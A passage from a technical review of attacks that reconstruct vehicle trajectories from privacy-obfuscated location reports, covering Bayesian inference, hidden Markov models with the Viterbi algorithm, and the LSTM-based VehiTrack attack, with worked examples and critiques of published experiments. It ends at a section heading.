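Oya and colleagues' *Back to the Drawing Board* describes a deliberately bad defence called the coin mechanism, in which the user flips a weighted coin and reports either the exact location or a fixed central point. Yet if a study measures privacy and service quality by the same distance, no other method achieves a higher average attacker error for the same average loss of quality.

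The five-junction example shows how misleading this is. Suppose a car reports its true junction 32% of the time and C otherwise. The EIE is 163 m, the same as for the original matrix, and so is the average displacement. But about one report in four is now A, B, D or E, and any of these reveals the car's true junction with certainty. The scheme also violates geo-indistinguishability at every value of ε, because only a car at A can report A.

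Oya and colleagues suggest also checking the entropy of the posterior. Shokri and colleagues had rejected entropy because it doesn't track the attacker's error, but Oya and colleagues consider it a useful addition for that same reason. In the example, entropy does reveal a difference, since the attacker's average remaining uncertainty is 1.93 bits with the original matrix and 1.71 bits with the coin. The difference is small for such a serious flaw because this entropy is itself an average over all reports.

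The average error over a journey can be misleading. For example, two drivers might each send 40 reports, two of them from home. The attacker misses the first driver by 100 m on the road and 2,000 m at home, and the second by 205 m on the road and 5 m at home. Both averages are 195 m, but only the second driver's home is exposed.

The largest error on a trajectory doesn't show whether the attacker found a sensitive place such as the driver's home. *Learning to Attack* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) reports this figure alongside the average and calls it the worst-case deviation. It is the worst case for the attacker, since it measures the point of the trip where the driver was best hidden. A largest error of 2,000 m could mean that the home was well protected, or that the attacker found the home exactly and made one bad guess on a motorway.

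The share of points recovered exactly is closer to what a driver might worry about, but it ignores how far off the wrong guesses are. An attack that is always 20 m off scores zero if the grid is fine enough, while one that is right half the time and 5 km off otherwise scores 50%. Measuring the share of guesses within a stated distance, such as 100 m, reduces this problem. Researchers still have to measure the error at homes or clinics separately to tell whether those places are exposed.

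## Attacks built on Bayes' rule and hidden Markov models

A sequence attack depends on the transition probability p(i,j), the probability that a car at junction i will be at junction j when it sends its next report.

### From one report to the next

As in Xiao and Xiong's model, the posterior after one report supplies the prior for the next. If the attacker gives junction i the probability Pₙ(i) after the nth report, the prior for junction j at the next report is

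πₙ₊₁(j) = Σᵢ Pₙ(i)·p(i,j)

The attacker then combines this prior with the new report using Bayes' rule. Min and colleagues design their defence against an attacker who uses transition probabilities and, at each step, makes the guess with the smallest expected error. *Personalized 3D Spatiotemporal Trajectory Privacy Protection with Differential and Distortion Geo-Perturbation* (2025) describes the same attack for positions that include height. The guesses, put in order, form the reconstructed trajectory.

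Suppose the attacker knows that a car on the five-junction road moves exactly one junction east between reports, and the car reports B, B and D. The car must have started at A, B or C to have room for two moves, and the attacker considers these three equally likely. After the first report, the probabilities for A, B and C are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The car then moves one junction east, so these become the prior probabilities for B, C and D. After the second report of B, the probabilities are 4/9 each for B and C and 1/9 for D.

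The third report breaks the tie. Only three paths are possible, so it is easy to check the result by comparing them directly:

| Path | Probability of reporting B, B, D | Attacker's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/108 | 4/13 |
| B-C-D | 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/54 | 8/13 |
| C-D-E | 1/6 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/432 | 1/13 |

The last report also changes the attacker's estimate of the second position, making C twice as likely as B. An attacker who considered each report separately would guess B, B and D, a route this car can't have driven. Together, the three reports favour B-C-D over C-D-E by 8 to 1, the most that geo-indistinguishability allows for paths that stay one junction apart. They favour B-C-D over A-B-C by only 2 to 1, because the second report favours A-B-C.

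The best guess for the last position is D. It misses by 200 m with probability 5/13, so the expected error is about 77 m, compared with about 158 m for an attacker who uses the last report alone. Most of this improvement comes from knowing how the car moves. An attacker who knew this but saw only the last report could rule out A and B, and would have an expected error of 100 m. The first two reports reduce the error by another 23 m. An experiment that only compares a sequence attack with a plain single-report attack can't separate these two effects.

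### Finding the most probable path

Real cars wait at lights and turn onto other roads, so an attacker has to consider far more than three paths. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the true positions are the hidden states. The attacker scores a path by multiplying together the prior probability of its starting point, the transition probabilities of its moves, and the obfuscation-matrix entries for the reported positions.

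With 500 locations and 40 reports, there are about 10¹⁰⁸ possible sequences, too many to score one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring sequence without listing them all. According to *Privacy Preservation in Location-Based Services* (2018), the algorithm dates from 1967 and was first used for convolutional codes, which protect transmitted data against errors. That study applied it to a privacy defence in which users send decoy locations along with their real one, and found that it could identify many of the real locations even on a short trajectory.

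The algorithm works because the best path to a junction must arrive from some other junction (or from the same one, if the car waited), and the part before that last move must itself be the best path to the earlier junction. The attacker therefore has to remember only one path to each junction. If oₙ is the nth report and vₙ(j) is the score of the best path that ends at j, then

v₁(j) = π(j)·z(j,o₁)

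vₙ(j) = z(j,oₙ) · maxᵢ [ vₙ₋₁(i)·p(i,j) ]

To score junction j after a new report, the attacker takes each junction i from which the car could have come and multiplies the best score at i by the probability of moving from i to j. They keep the highest result, record which i produced it, and multiply the result by the probability that a car at j would send the new report. After the last report, they start from the junction with the highest score and follow the recorded junctions backwards. For 500 locations and 40 reports, this takes about 10 million comparisons.

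To give the algorithm a choice, suppose the car now moves one junction east with probability 3/4 and stays where it is with probability 1/4. It again starts at A, B or C and reports B, B and D. Leaving out factors that are the same for every path, moving has weight 3 and staying has weight 1. A report of B has weights 4, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for true junctions A to E, and a report of D has weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and 4.

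| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first report (B) | 4 | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| After the second report (B) | 16, from A | 96, from A | 96, from B | 24, from C | – |
| After the third report (D) | 16, from A | 192, from B | 1,152, from B | 2,304, from C | 288, from D |

To score B after the second report, the attacker compares two paths. A car arriving from A scores 4 × 3 = 12 and one that stayed at B scores 8 × 1 = 8, so the attacker keeps the path from A and multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96. At the end, D has the highest score. The best path to D came through C, and the best path to C came from B, so the answer is again B-C-D.

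The attacker should be less confident than before. Twelve paths are now possible, and B-C-D has only 39% of the total probability. The expected error at the last position is about 118 m instead of 77 m, because the attacker is less certain how the car moves.

The Viterbi path is the path most likely to be right at every position at once, but it may not have the smallest average error. To minimise that error, the attacker needs the posterior for each moment. The forward-backward algorithm calculates it by working through the reports once from each end, adding up the scores of all the paths through a junction instead of keeping only the best. In the example, both methods give B, C and D, but on a real map they can differ. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Viterbi can represent the worst case a driver might face. For EIE, this is not quite right, because an attacker who chose the best guess at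 each moment could come closer on average.

### Learning how traffic moves

An attacker can estimate transition probabilities from recorded vehicle movements. For each short time slot, Qiu and colleagues divide the number of vehicles that went from i to j by the number at i when the slot began. They do this separately for different times so that the probabilities can reflect rush hour. If the target's reports are several slots apart, the attacker multiplies the transition matrices for the slots in between. In the example, a car that moves to the next junction with probability 3/4 in each slot will, after two slots, have moved two junctions with probability 9/16, one junction with probability 6/16 and none with probability 1/16.

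Simple counting assigns zero probability to any turn that no recorded vehicle made, so every path that includes the turn also scores zero, whatever the target reports. This is useful when the turn is illegal, but it guarantees a mistake when the target makes a legal turn that the recorded drivers happened not to make. *Understanding Vulnerabilities of Location Privacy Mechanisms against Mobility Prediction Attacks* (Riaz, Dürr and Rothermel, 2017) avoids the problem by adding a small number to every count, and a larger one when the records have more gaps.

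Attackers can also estimate transition probabilities without a record of true positions. They start with rough values, infer the likely paths from the disguised reports, re-estimate the probabilities from those paths, and repeat until the probabilities barely change. The standard version of this procedure is the Baum-Welch algorithm. It may produce poor estimates if the starting values are bad, because it only guarantees that no small change would improve the fit.

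### The attack on Shenzhen taxis

Qiu and colleagues tested an HMM with traffic counts in Shenzhen and called it the "traffic flow aware" attack. Their data covered 15,610 taxis and 12,386 cars from a shared-ride service during 2015. They disguised each position in 42 target taxi traces independently, once with Laplace noise and once with noise optimised by a linear program. They then ran the Viterbi algorithm on the disguised positions.

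The attack's EIE was on average 87.28% lower than that of a single-report Bayesian attack (87.97% lower with Laplace noise and 86.58% lower with the optimised noise). The single-report attack was a reasonable baseline because it chose the guess with the smallest expected error.

The more informative comparison is with a second HMM, which learned its transition probabilities from the disguised reports instead of traffic records. The traffic-aware attack's error was 62.65% lower on average. If these percentages refer to average errors, the HMM without traffic data had about 71% less error than the single-report attack under Laplace noise, and about 60% less under the optimised noise. An attacker without traffic data could therefore have achieved most of the improvement. Withholding public traffic records would have made the taxis harder to follow, but would not have restored the privacy they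 had against the single-report attack.

It is unclear how much noise the attacked data contained. Qiu and colleagues give ε as 100 per km, which for planar Laplace noise would mean an average displacement of only 20 m. But their formula divides each distance by the largest distance in the region, as in the Rome experiment. The opposite corners of their map are about 97 km apart, so the effective ε may be closer to 1 per km, with an average displacement of around 2 km.

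The experiment is good evidence that the sequence helps an attacker a great deal, but the published errors are poor evidence of how close the attacker gets to the car. *RoadAdaptor*, a 2020 draft of the same work by Qiu, Yan and colleagues, reports the same two percentages against the single-report attack, also for 42 taxis. Yet the errors in the draft's graphs range up to 2 km, and those in the 2022 version only up to 0.3 km. An 87% reduction is possible on either scale, but it would leave about 250 m of a 2 km error and only 40 m of a 0.3 km error.

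The choice of targets may also have helped the attack. All 42 taxis came from the dataset that supplied the traffic counts, and Qiu and colleagues do not say that they excluded the targets from the counts. On a quiet street in a short time slot, the target could be one of very few cars recorded, in which case the counts would partly reveal its route. When Yadav and colleagues later used an HMM as a baseline for taxis in Rome and San Francisco, its error was only about 15% to 60% lower than that of their single-report attack, depending on the city and the noise.

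Adding noise raised the single-report attack's error more than the HMM's, which fits the idea that the HMM attack works by comparing neighbouring reports. According to Qiu and colleagues, this is because a report far from the true position is often hard to reconcile with the previous one, so the HMM can more easily discount it. Extra noise may therefore protect a single report well but do little to protect a whole drive.

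In the 2020 draft, the HMM's error tended to be higher for taxis with more time between reports, with correlations of 0.40 under Laplace noise and 0.37 under the optimised noise. The single-report attack showed almost no such correlation. Mendes and colleagues, however, found that the error at reporting times hardly changed with the interval. The two findings are compatible, because Mendes and colleagues tested intervals of one to ten minutes, while the Shenzhen taxis mostly reported less than 100 seconds apart. After several minutes in a city, a car's last position is much less useful for estimating where it is now.

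This is still weak evidence for a particular reporting interval. With 42 taxis, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6. The reporting intervals were also not assigned at random, so the taxis differed in other ways. A better test would remove some of the reports from the same trajectories.

### Attacks on enlarged regions

Some services hide a vehicle's location by publishing a larger region that contains it. The sequence of regions can still help an attacker narrow down the location, because a car in one region can reach only certain parts of the next in the time between reports. The attacker cannot average out the error, however, because these services add no random displacement.

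Riaz and colleagues attacked regions of this kind using a year of check-ins by 278 people. The hidden states were types of place, such as a hospital or a restaurant, and each published region contained several types. They trained an HMM on each person's past data and used the forward-backward algorithm to infer which type of place the person had visited. The attack recovered up to half of the sensitive visits with at least 80% precision, even when the past data had also been disguised. However, the disguise was only partial, because the defence published exact locations whenever a person was outside the protected regions. The check-ins were not vehicle trips, so the result is more relevant to inferring a driver's habits than to following a car along a street.

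Cui and colleagues set a harder task in 2025, with no true positions available for training. Their data included taxi trips in Porto and GPS traces from part of Beijing in the GeoLife dataset. They divided the map into square cells, about 149 m wide in Porto and 99 m in Beijing, and replaced each true cell with a region of at least ten cells. They expanded each region evenly around the true cell, then shifted it two cells north, south, east or west.

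Their attack begins with the Baum-Welch algorithm and then refines the HMM by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to a score. The attacker can't score a guess against the true position, so they work out which region the service would have published if the guess were right, assuming it would be centred on the guessed cell. A large overlap with the region actually published raises the probabilities that led to the guess, and a small one lowers them. The program makes 50 passes through the data, alternating between forward and reverse order, so that later regions can help locate earlier positions.

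Cui and colleagues compared the attack with picking a cell at random from each region. The attack reduced the average error from 461 m to 360 m on the Porto taxis (about 22%) and from 265 m to 204 m on GeoLife (about 23%). They also averaged the largest error on each trajectory. The attack reduced this from 532 m to 427 m on GeoLife but not on the Porto taxis, where it was 749 m for the attack and 746 m for random guessing.

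A random guess is a very weak opponent, and the way the regions were made offers a much better one. Since each region was shifted by exactly two cells, its centre is always two cells from the true position. An attacker who guessed the centre every time would have these errors:

| Data | Random cell | Attack by Cui and colleagues | Centre of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto taxis | 461 m | 360 m | 298 m |
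| GeoLife | 265 m | 204 m | 199 m |
| Synthetic trips, Chengdu | 285 m | 196 m | 195 m |
| Synthetic trips, Xi'an | 278 m | 198 m | 195 m |

Guessing the centre of each region does at least as well as the attack on all four datasets, and it needs no training and no sequence. Its largest error is also two cells, so on the Porto taxis it would be 298 m instead of 749 m. When the regions are not shifted, the centre is the true position, but the attack still misses by 213 m on the Porto taxis and 113 m on GeoLife. An attacker needs little inside knowledge to guess the centre, because the attack's scoring step already assumes that regions are centred on the true cell.

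The experiment therefore shows that the attack extracts some information from the regions, but not that this information comes from their sequence. To establish that, Cui and colleagues would have needed to show that their attack outperforms the best attack on each region alone. Using an HMM also does not always improve results. A version that skipped some of the reinforcement updates did worse than random guessing on three of the four datasets, with an average error of 322 m on GeoLife.

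This does not make enlarged regions safe. An attacker could easily find the true cell if the publisher always placed it near the centre, and would have more reason to use the sequence if the placement were unpredictable. The experiment would be more informative if the position and shape of the regions revealed less about the true cell.

### What a one-step model leaves out

In an ordinary HMM, the probability of the next position depends only on the current one, so two cars at the same junction have the same probabilities for their next move, even if they arrived from opposite directions. The attack still uses the whole series of reports, since each one affects the scores of complete paths.

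This can be a serious flaw on an ordinary two-way street. If traffic on the five-junction road is equally heavy in both directions, half of the cars recorded at C go on to D and half to B, so the HMM gives every car at C an even chance of going either way. A car that has just come from B is very likely to continue to D, but the HMM gives it a 50% chance of making a U-turn.

The attacker can fix this case by treating "at C, heading east" and "at C, heading west" as separate states. Including the previous location in every state is more general, but 500 locations could then require up to 250,000 states. Roads rule out most of these pairs, especially when reports are close together. The attacker would still have to divide the same traffic records among more states and estimate each probability from fewer cars.

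Chen, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Context-Aware Metric Differential Privacy for Vehicle Trajectory Data*, tested how many earlier positions help to predict a taxi's current position, using trips in Rome and Porto. They grouped the trips by hour, speed and part of the city. In each group, they tested whether the position two steps back still helped with the prediction when the previous position was already known. If the test indicated that it did, they added it to the known positions and tested the next older one, stopping when a test no longer found a clear dependence.

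The number of positions needed varied, so one step was not always enough. In Rome, the evidence that older positions matter was much stronger at higher speeds. The rank correlation between speed and the tests' p-values was −0.71, compared with only −0.13 in Porto, where a low p-value is evidence against independence. The evidence in Rome was also weaker in the centre than in the suburbs, probably because a car on a fast suburban road usually keeps going the same way, while one in the centre can turn at the next corner.

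These tests don't measure how many metres of accuracy an HMM loses by ignoring older positions. A p-value depends on the number of trips in the group as well as the strength of the connection, and a test that finds no clear connection does not prove that there is none. The results do suggest where a longer memory should help most. Yadav and colleagues attribute the advantage of their LSTM attack to such longer connections, and an HMM that tracked each car's direction would be a fairer comparison for testing that explanation.

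## An LSTM attack on noisy taxi traces: VehiTrack

An attacker who wants to give an HMM a longer memory has to add states by hand. Alternatively, the attacker can train a neural network on past trips, and the training determines what information to carry forward. Yadav and colleagues did this in VehiTrack, which feeds the output of a simpler Bayesian step, based on the road map, into an LSTM.

### How an LSTM reads a sequence

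An LSTM processes a series one item at a time and updates a set of numbers, called the memory, after each item. The update is controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. A gate of 0 blocks the number it multiplies, and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Take a network with a single memory number. After the nth report, the memory cₙ and the output hₙ are

cₙ = fₙ·cₙ₋₁ + iₙ·gₙ

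hₙ = oₙ·tanh(cₙ)

The forget gate fₙ sets how much of the old memory survives. The input gate iₙ sets how much of the new content gₙ enters, and the output gate oₙ sets how much of the memory appears in the output. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network calculates its gates from the current input xₙ and its own previous output. For the forget gate, the formula is

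fₙ = σ(w·xₙ + u·hₙ₋₁ + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other two gates use the same formula with their own values of w, u and b, and so does the new content, with tanh in place of σ. Training sets these values, which then stay the same for every report.

Suppose a network for the five-junction road stored direction in its memory number, positive for east and negative for west. The car appears to be heading east in the first reports, so the input gate opens to 0.9, the new content is 0.8 and the memory becomes 0.72. The car then waits at C for ten reports, which contain no information about direction. If the input gate stays shut and the forget gate stays at 0.98, the memory is still 0.59 when the car moves off. With a forget gate of 0.5, it would be 0.0007 and the direction would be lost. If the car later turns back, a low forget gate and an open input gate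 replace the old value with a negative one.

A real network has many memory numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings like this. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the series to find which weights to change. In simpler networks, the correction tends to shrink at every step. If it halved each time, it would be about a trillion times smaller after forty reports. An LSTM can keep the factor closer to 1, and at 0.98 per step, 45% of the correction would remain. This lets it learn connections between distant reports, though it may not.

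A network that only reads forwards has to estimate the car's second position before it reads the third report. In the earlier example with reports of B, B and D, the third report made C more likely than B as the second position. A bidirectional LSTM runs one network from the first report to the last and another from the last to the first, then combines their outputs at each moment. This resembles the forward-backward algorithm for an HMM. It suits completed journeys better than live tracking, where later reports aren't available yet.

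### Phase 1: ruling out junctions

The attacker starts with the junctions that were still plausible after the previous report. From each one, they find every junction a car could reach before the next report, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the quickest routes from one point to all others. Travel times can vary with traffic, so the reachable area may be smaller at rush hour.

To save computation, the attacker first discards junctions that are too far away in a straight line. At 50 km/h a car covers about 280 m in 20 seconds, so it can't reach a junction 300 m away, whatever the roads are like. Yadav and colleagues prove that this filter never discards a reachable junction, because a road can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, and every junction along a fast enough route is also close enough to be kept. The proof assumes that nobody breaks the speed limit,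 which is probably not true of all taxi drivers.

The attacker then applies Bayes' rule to the reachable junctions and drops any whose posterior probability falls below a fixed threshold. The remaining junctions become the starting points for the next report.

On the five-junction road, suppose a car can move at most one junction between reports, the threshold is 10%, and the attacker's prior gives all junctions equal probability. The car reports A and then D. After the first report, the probabilities for A to E are 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%, so the attacker drops D and E. From A, B and C, the car can reach A, B, C or D. Applying Bayes' rule to the second report gives these four junctions probabilities of 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%. The attacker drops A, and D is now the most likely location.

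This overrates D. A car at D now must have been at C, D or E before, and the first report left only a 23% chance of that. The published formula for phase 1 carries forward the list of surviving junctions but not their probabilities, so it applies the general prior again at each new report. An HMM keeps the probabilities and, if the car is equally likely to stay put or move to any neighbouring junction, gives D only 26%, less than B at 31%. The best guess is then C, which lies between them and has an expected error of 191 m, compared with 265 m for D.

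Dropping junctions can also cause lasting mistakes. If an unlucky report pushes the true junction below the threshold, the attacker computes the next reachable area from the wrong junctions. The true position can return to the set later only if the car could have reached it from one of the junctions that were kept.

### Phase 2: training on trips with known answers

Phase 1 turns each report into a list of probabilities, one for every junction on the map. Junctions outside the reachable area get a probability of zero. The attacker feeds these lists in order to a network with five LSTM layers, including layers that read the sequence in opposite directions. For each moment, the network returns a score for every junction, and the attacker picks the junction with the highest score.

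To train the network, the attacker needs trips whose true positions they know. They take recorded trajectories of other vehicles, disguise every position with the target's obfuscation matrix, and run phase 1 on the result. The training inputs then contain the same kinds of error as the target's data, including the overconfidence in the example above, so the network can learn to correct them. Because the noise is random, a single disguised copy of a trip may be unrepresentative, so Yadav and colleagues made 20 copies of each.

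Training uses cross-entropy loss, which in its usual form depends only on the probability the network gives to the true junction. Suppose the car is at D and two versions of the network both give D a probability of 50%. The first gives the remaining 50% to C, 200 m away, and the second gives it to A, 600 m away. Both get the same loss, although the second version's wrong guesses would be three times as far from the car. An attacker who wanted the lowest EIE might do better with a loss that accounts for distance.

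The network also predicts each position separately, so its predictions may not form a route that a car could have driven. The Viterbi algorithm, by contrast, always returns a complete path that is possible under its model.

### The tests in Rome and San Francisco

The Rome data contain 367,052 trajectories from about 320 taxis, and the San Francisco data contain 34,564 from 536. Both datasets cover about a month. Yadav and colleagues used the streets within 20 km of a central point in Rome and within 10 km of one in San Francisco. They randomly selected 100 trajectories in each city, with a position about every 20 seconds. They disguised every position in two ways, with Laplace noise and with noise optimised by a linear program.

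They compared VehiTrack with phase 1 on its own, the HMM attack by Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2022), and a single-report Bayesian attack that picks the most probable junction. Each cell below gives the EIEs in kilometres for ε = 5, 7.5 and 10.

| Attack | Rome, Laplace | San Francisco, Laplace | Rome, linear program | San Francisco, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-report Bayes | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.40 |
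| Phase 1 alone | 0.63 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.32 |
| HMM | 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.33 |
| VehiTrack | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.20 |

VehiTrack has the lowest error in all twelve comparisons, but the LSTM's contribution varies widely by city and type of noise. Averaged over the three budgets, the HMM achieved 91% of VehiTrack's improvement over the single-report attack in Rome with Laplace noise, 74% in San Francisco with Laplace noise, and 62% in Rome with the optimised noise. In San Francisco with the optimised noise, it achieved a third, and phase 1 alone did slightly better than the HMM.

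A driver in Rome would therefore have been nearly as exposed to the older attack if the app used Laplace noise. The HMM was also at a slight disadvantage because Viterbi paths don't minimise the average error, and a better-tuned HMM might have narrowed the remaining 0.04 km gap.

The tests also suggest that strengthening the optimised noise can make the data much less useful while adding little privacy. In Rome, lowering the privacy budget from ε = 10 to ε = 5 raised the average error in estimated travel distance from 0.29 km to 0.53 km, a substantial loss for a service that matches cars with passengers. The single-report attack's error rose by 0.09 km, and VehiTrack's by only 0.02 km.

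VehiTrack's error stays between 0.19 and 0.22 km whatever the city, noise or privacy budget. The sequence of positions may let the attacker remove nearly all the noise, or the network may miss by about 0.2 km even when there is hardly any noise, perhaps because it has too few training examples from quiet streets. Testing it on positions with almost no noise would distinguish these explanations, but Yadav and colleagues report no such test.

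### What ruling out junctions achieved

Yadav and colleagues write that using the road map to eliminate locations in phase 1 contributes significantly to the attack's accuracy. In Rome, this phase eliminated about 82% of the locations within the range of the noise. For San Francisco, they report 81% in one part of the paper and 89% in another.

The table doesn't support this for Rome with Laplace noise, where Phase 1 alone lowered the single-report attack's error by only 3%, from about 0.64 km to 0.62 km. The reduction was 39% in San Francisco with Laplace noise. With the optimised noise, it was 25% in Rome and 21% in San Francisco.

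An attacker can rule out many junctions without learning much, because most of them may already have been improbable. If a car on the five-junction road reports D and the attacker rules out A and B, that removes 40% of the junctions but only 16% of the probability, and D remains the best guess. Phase 1 uses the same prior and matrix as the single-report attack, so if the attacker picks the most probable junction in both attacks, the answer changes only when the single-report attack's choice is unreachable.

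This doesn't explain why the same step worked so much better in San Francisco. The street networks, map sizes and numbers of recorded trips all differ, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The LSTM reduced the error in Rome from 0.62 km to 0.21 km using only the posteriors from phase 1. These posteriors evidently contained much more information than the most probable junction at each moment. The HMM also extracted most of this information, which suggests that the important step was combining evidence from several reports.

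Yadav and colleagues removed phase 2 to see what it contributed, but they didn't remove phase 1. A network given ordinary single-report posteriors might have done as well, or pruning might have made the training much easier. They also didn't compare VehiTrack with the earlier LSTM attack by Buchholz and colleagues, which takes protected trajectories directly as input, without a Bayesian step.

### Does a longer memory explain the advantage?

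According to Yadav and colleagues, VehiTrack beats the HMM because the LSTM can use connections between distant positions. They tested this on trajectories with more than 40 positions, or over 13 minutes of driving, and concluded that VehiTrack's lead was larger on these.

The published percentages only partly agree. Each percentage below is how much lower VehiTrack's error was than another attack's. The calculated columns are averages over both kinds of noise and all three budgets in the error table.

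| Compared with | Rome, all (published) | Rome, all (calculated) | Rome, long (published) | San Francisco, all (calculated) | San Francisco, long (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-report Bayes | 50% | 55% | 51% | 53% | 42% |
| Phase 1 alone | 41% | 45% | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| HMM | 42% | 19% | 49% | 33% | 29% |

In Rome, VehiTrack's lead over the HMM grew on long trajectories, but its lead over phase 1 shrank. If the San Francisco figures also average over both kinds of noise, all three leads there were smaller on long trajectories. The comparison with the HMM in Rome is doubtful, because the published lead for all trajectories is about twice the lead calculated from the table of errors. Elsewhere in the work, the lead over the HMM in Rome is 14% with Laplace noise and 22% with the optimised noise.

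The headline results are also inconsistent, though less so. Yadav and colleagues report in their abstract that VehiTrack reduced the single-report attack's error by 61.20% with Laplace noise and 47.35% with the optimised noise, averaged over the two cities. Their introduction gives 61.51% and 48.15%, and also 66.58% and 51.17% for tests in Rome. The table of errors gives about 67% and 44% for Rome and 57% and 50% for San Francisco. These differences don't change the order of the attacks, but the table is safer to use than any one percentage.

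A later study by the same research group suggests that long connections matter less. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict how many earlier positions a taxi's current position depends on. It predicted two or fewer in 99.8% of cases in Rome and in every case in Porto. These predictions may be too low, since the network failed to detect 27% of the cases in Rome where a statistical test had found that an older position mattered. They also compared two versions of a defence, one that used a varying number of previous positions and one that always used a single previous position. The single-position version's utility loss was only about 3% to 8% higher.

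Older reports still help an attacker estimate those two positions, but an HMM already uses older reports this way. If two positions are nearly always enough, an HMM that tracks direction might match VehiTrack without a neural network, though nobody seems to have tested one.

### How much noise was there?

It is hard to tell how far the noise moved the taxis' reported positions. Doubling ε from 5 to 10 should halve the average displacement under planar Laplace noise. In Rome, however, the single-report attack's error fell only from 0.65 km to 0.64 km, and the error in estimated travel distance stayed at 0.24 km. Yadav and colleagues write that the errors rise with ε, but their table and explanation both indicate that they fall.

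If ε is an ordinary privacy budget per kilometre, the noise moves each location by an average of 0.4 km at ε = 5 and 0.2 km at ε = 10. The attacks then seem surprisingly weak. At ε = 10, treating each reported location as the true one would give an average error of 0.2 km, about the same as VehiTrack's and a third of the single-report attack's.

The printed formula divides by the largest distance in the region, which creates the opposite problem. The Rome map is about 40 km across, so ε = 5 would become 0.125 per km, and the average displacement on an unbounded map would be 16 km. With that much noise, a single-report attack could hardly get within 0.65 km of a taxi.

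A combination of the two could fit. Yadav and colleagues mention that the noise has a limited range. Suppose it never moves a report more than 1 km, but the mechanism still divides distances by 40 km when it computes probabilities. A report 1 km away would then be 88% as likely as one at the true position when ε = 5, and 78% as likely when ε = 10. Reports would be spread almost evenly over the area within 1 km, with an average displacement of 0.66 km at ε = 5 and 0.65 km at ε = 10. These distances are very close to the single-report attack's errors. The 1 km limit is a guess chosen to match those errors, so the agreement proves little, but a limited range would also explain why ε has so little effect.

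It would also mean that the noise didn't satisfy geo-indistinguishability. A car just inside the limit could send a report that a car just outside it never would, which geo-indistinguishability doesn't allow at any privacy budget. Genuine planar Laplace noise has no such limit. Nearly even noise with a sharp limit also helps a sequence attack, because each report rules out every location beyond the limit and the attacker can combine these exclusions along the road.

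At ε = 5 in Rome, the linear program's noise had a measured utility loss of 0.53 km, against 0.24 km for Laplace noise. The linear program's noise is chosen to minimise expected utility loss, so its expected loss could not be higher if the Laplace noise satisfied the same conditions on the same map. The choice of test trips could explain some of the difference, but more likely the two kinds of noise satisfied different conditions, so the Laplace and linear-program columns are not a fair comparison of the two defences.

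Anyone quoting the errors in metres should first check the noise calculation in the team's released code. The comparisons between attacks remain fair, but they may not hold for noise of a different shape.

### Familiar taxis and a known matrix

Yadav and colleagues don't say whether they removed the 100 test trajectories from the training data. If they didn't, the network was trained on 20 obfuscated copies of each test route and may have partly memorised the routes it was supposed to infer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test trajectories may overlap with their training data, but that matters less because they were measuring the quality of a service rather than the success of an attack.

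Even if training and testing used separate trajectories, the test would favour the attacker. The Rome data has more than 1,100 recorded trips per taxi, so a target's other trips are very likely to be in the training set. Passengers choose the destinations, which limits how much a driver's past trips reveal, but drivers also have favourite ranks and shortcuts. A test on drivers absent from the training data would be more convincing, and a test on private cars would be even more so.

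Wang, Yang and colleagues (*CANTraj*, 2026) used a stricter design to test attacks that reconstruct routes from a car's speed and steering signals. None of their 94 test drivers appear in the training data. They trained each learned method three times and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole drivers, since trips by the same person tend to be alike. Yadav and colleagues give no margins of error. With only 100 trajectories, it is hard to know whether the 0.04 km difference between VehiTrack and the HMM in Rome would hold for a different selection of trips or another training run.

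VehiTrack also depends on the attacker having the exact obfuscation matrix, both to apply Bayes' rule and to obfuscate the training trips. This assumption is demanding when the server calculates a new matrix for each time slot, because the attacker then needs all of them. Yadav and colleagues didn't test an attacker with a slightly wrong matrix, for instance one who assumes the noise is half its true strength. Such an attacker would trust each report too much in phase 1 and then train the network on examples with too little noise.

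A model trained on Rome can't be used in San Francisco because its inputs and outputs refer to particular junctions. The attacker has to collect trajectories and train again for every city. An HMM also needs local data, but traffic counts between junctions may be enough, whereas VehiTrack needs the complete trips of individual vehicles.

### Work since 2024

No independent replication of VehiTrack seems to have appeared by December 2026. Wang and colleagues cite it as background, but the six published attacks they rebuilt all start from signals inside the car. Chen and colleagues continue the original group's work on the defensive side, measuring how useful the disguised positions remain. They leave attackers who use a vehicle's recent movements to future research.

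Other recent sequence attacks, including those by Min and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, still rely on explicit transition probabilities. Cui and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks for assuming that a service disguises each position independently. Phase 1 of VehiTrack makes this assumption, since it treats each report as a separate draw from a matrix. Phase 2 could in principle avoid it, because the attacker creates the training examples and can disguise them with any method the attacker can imitate.

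Yadav and colleagues suggest replacing the LSTM with a transformer, a network that can relate every position in a series directly to every other instead of passing information along step by step. They already use a transformer in their defence, TransProtect, but no transformer version of the attack seems to have followed. One obstacle is the size of the input, which they propose to compress first. The Rome road network that Chen and colleagues use has 43,160 nodes, so a journey with 40 reports would produce about 1.7 million probabilities, nearly all of them zero.

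## Neural networks trained directly on published noisy trajectories

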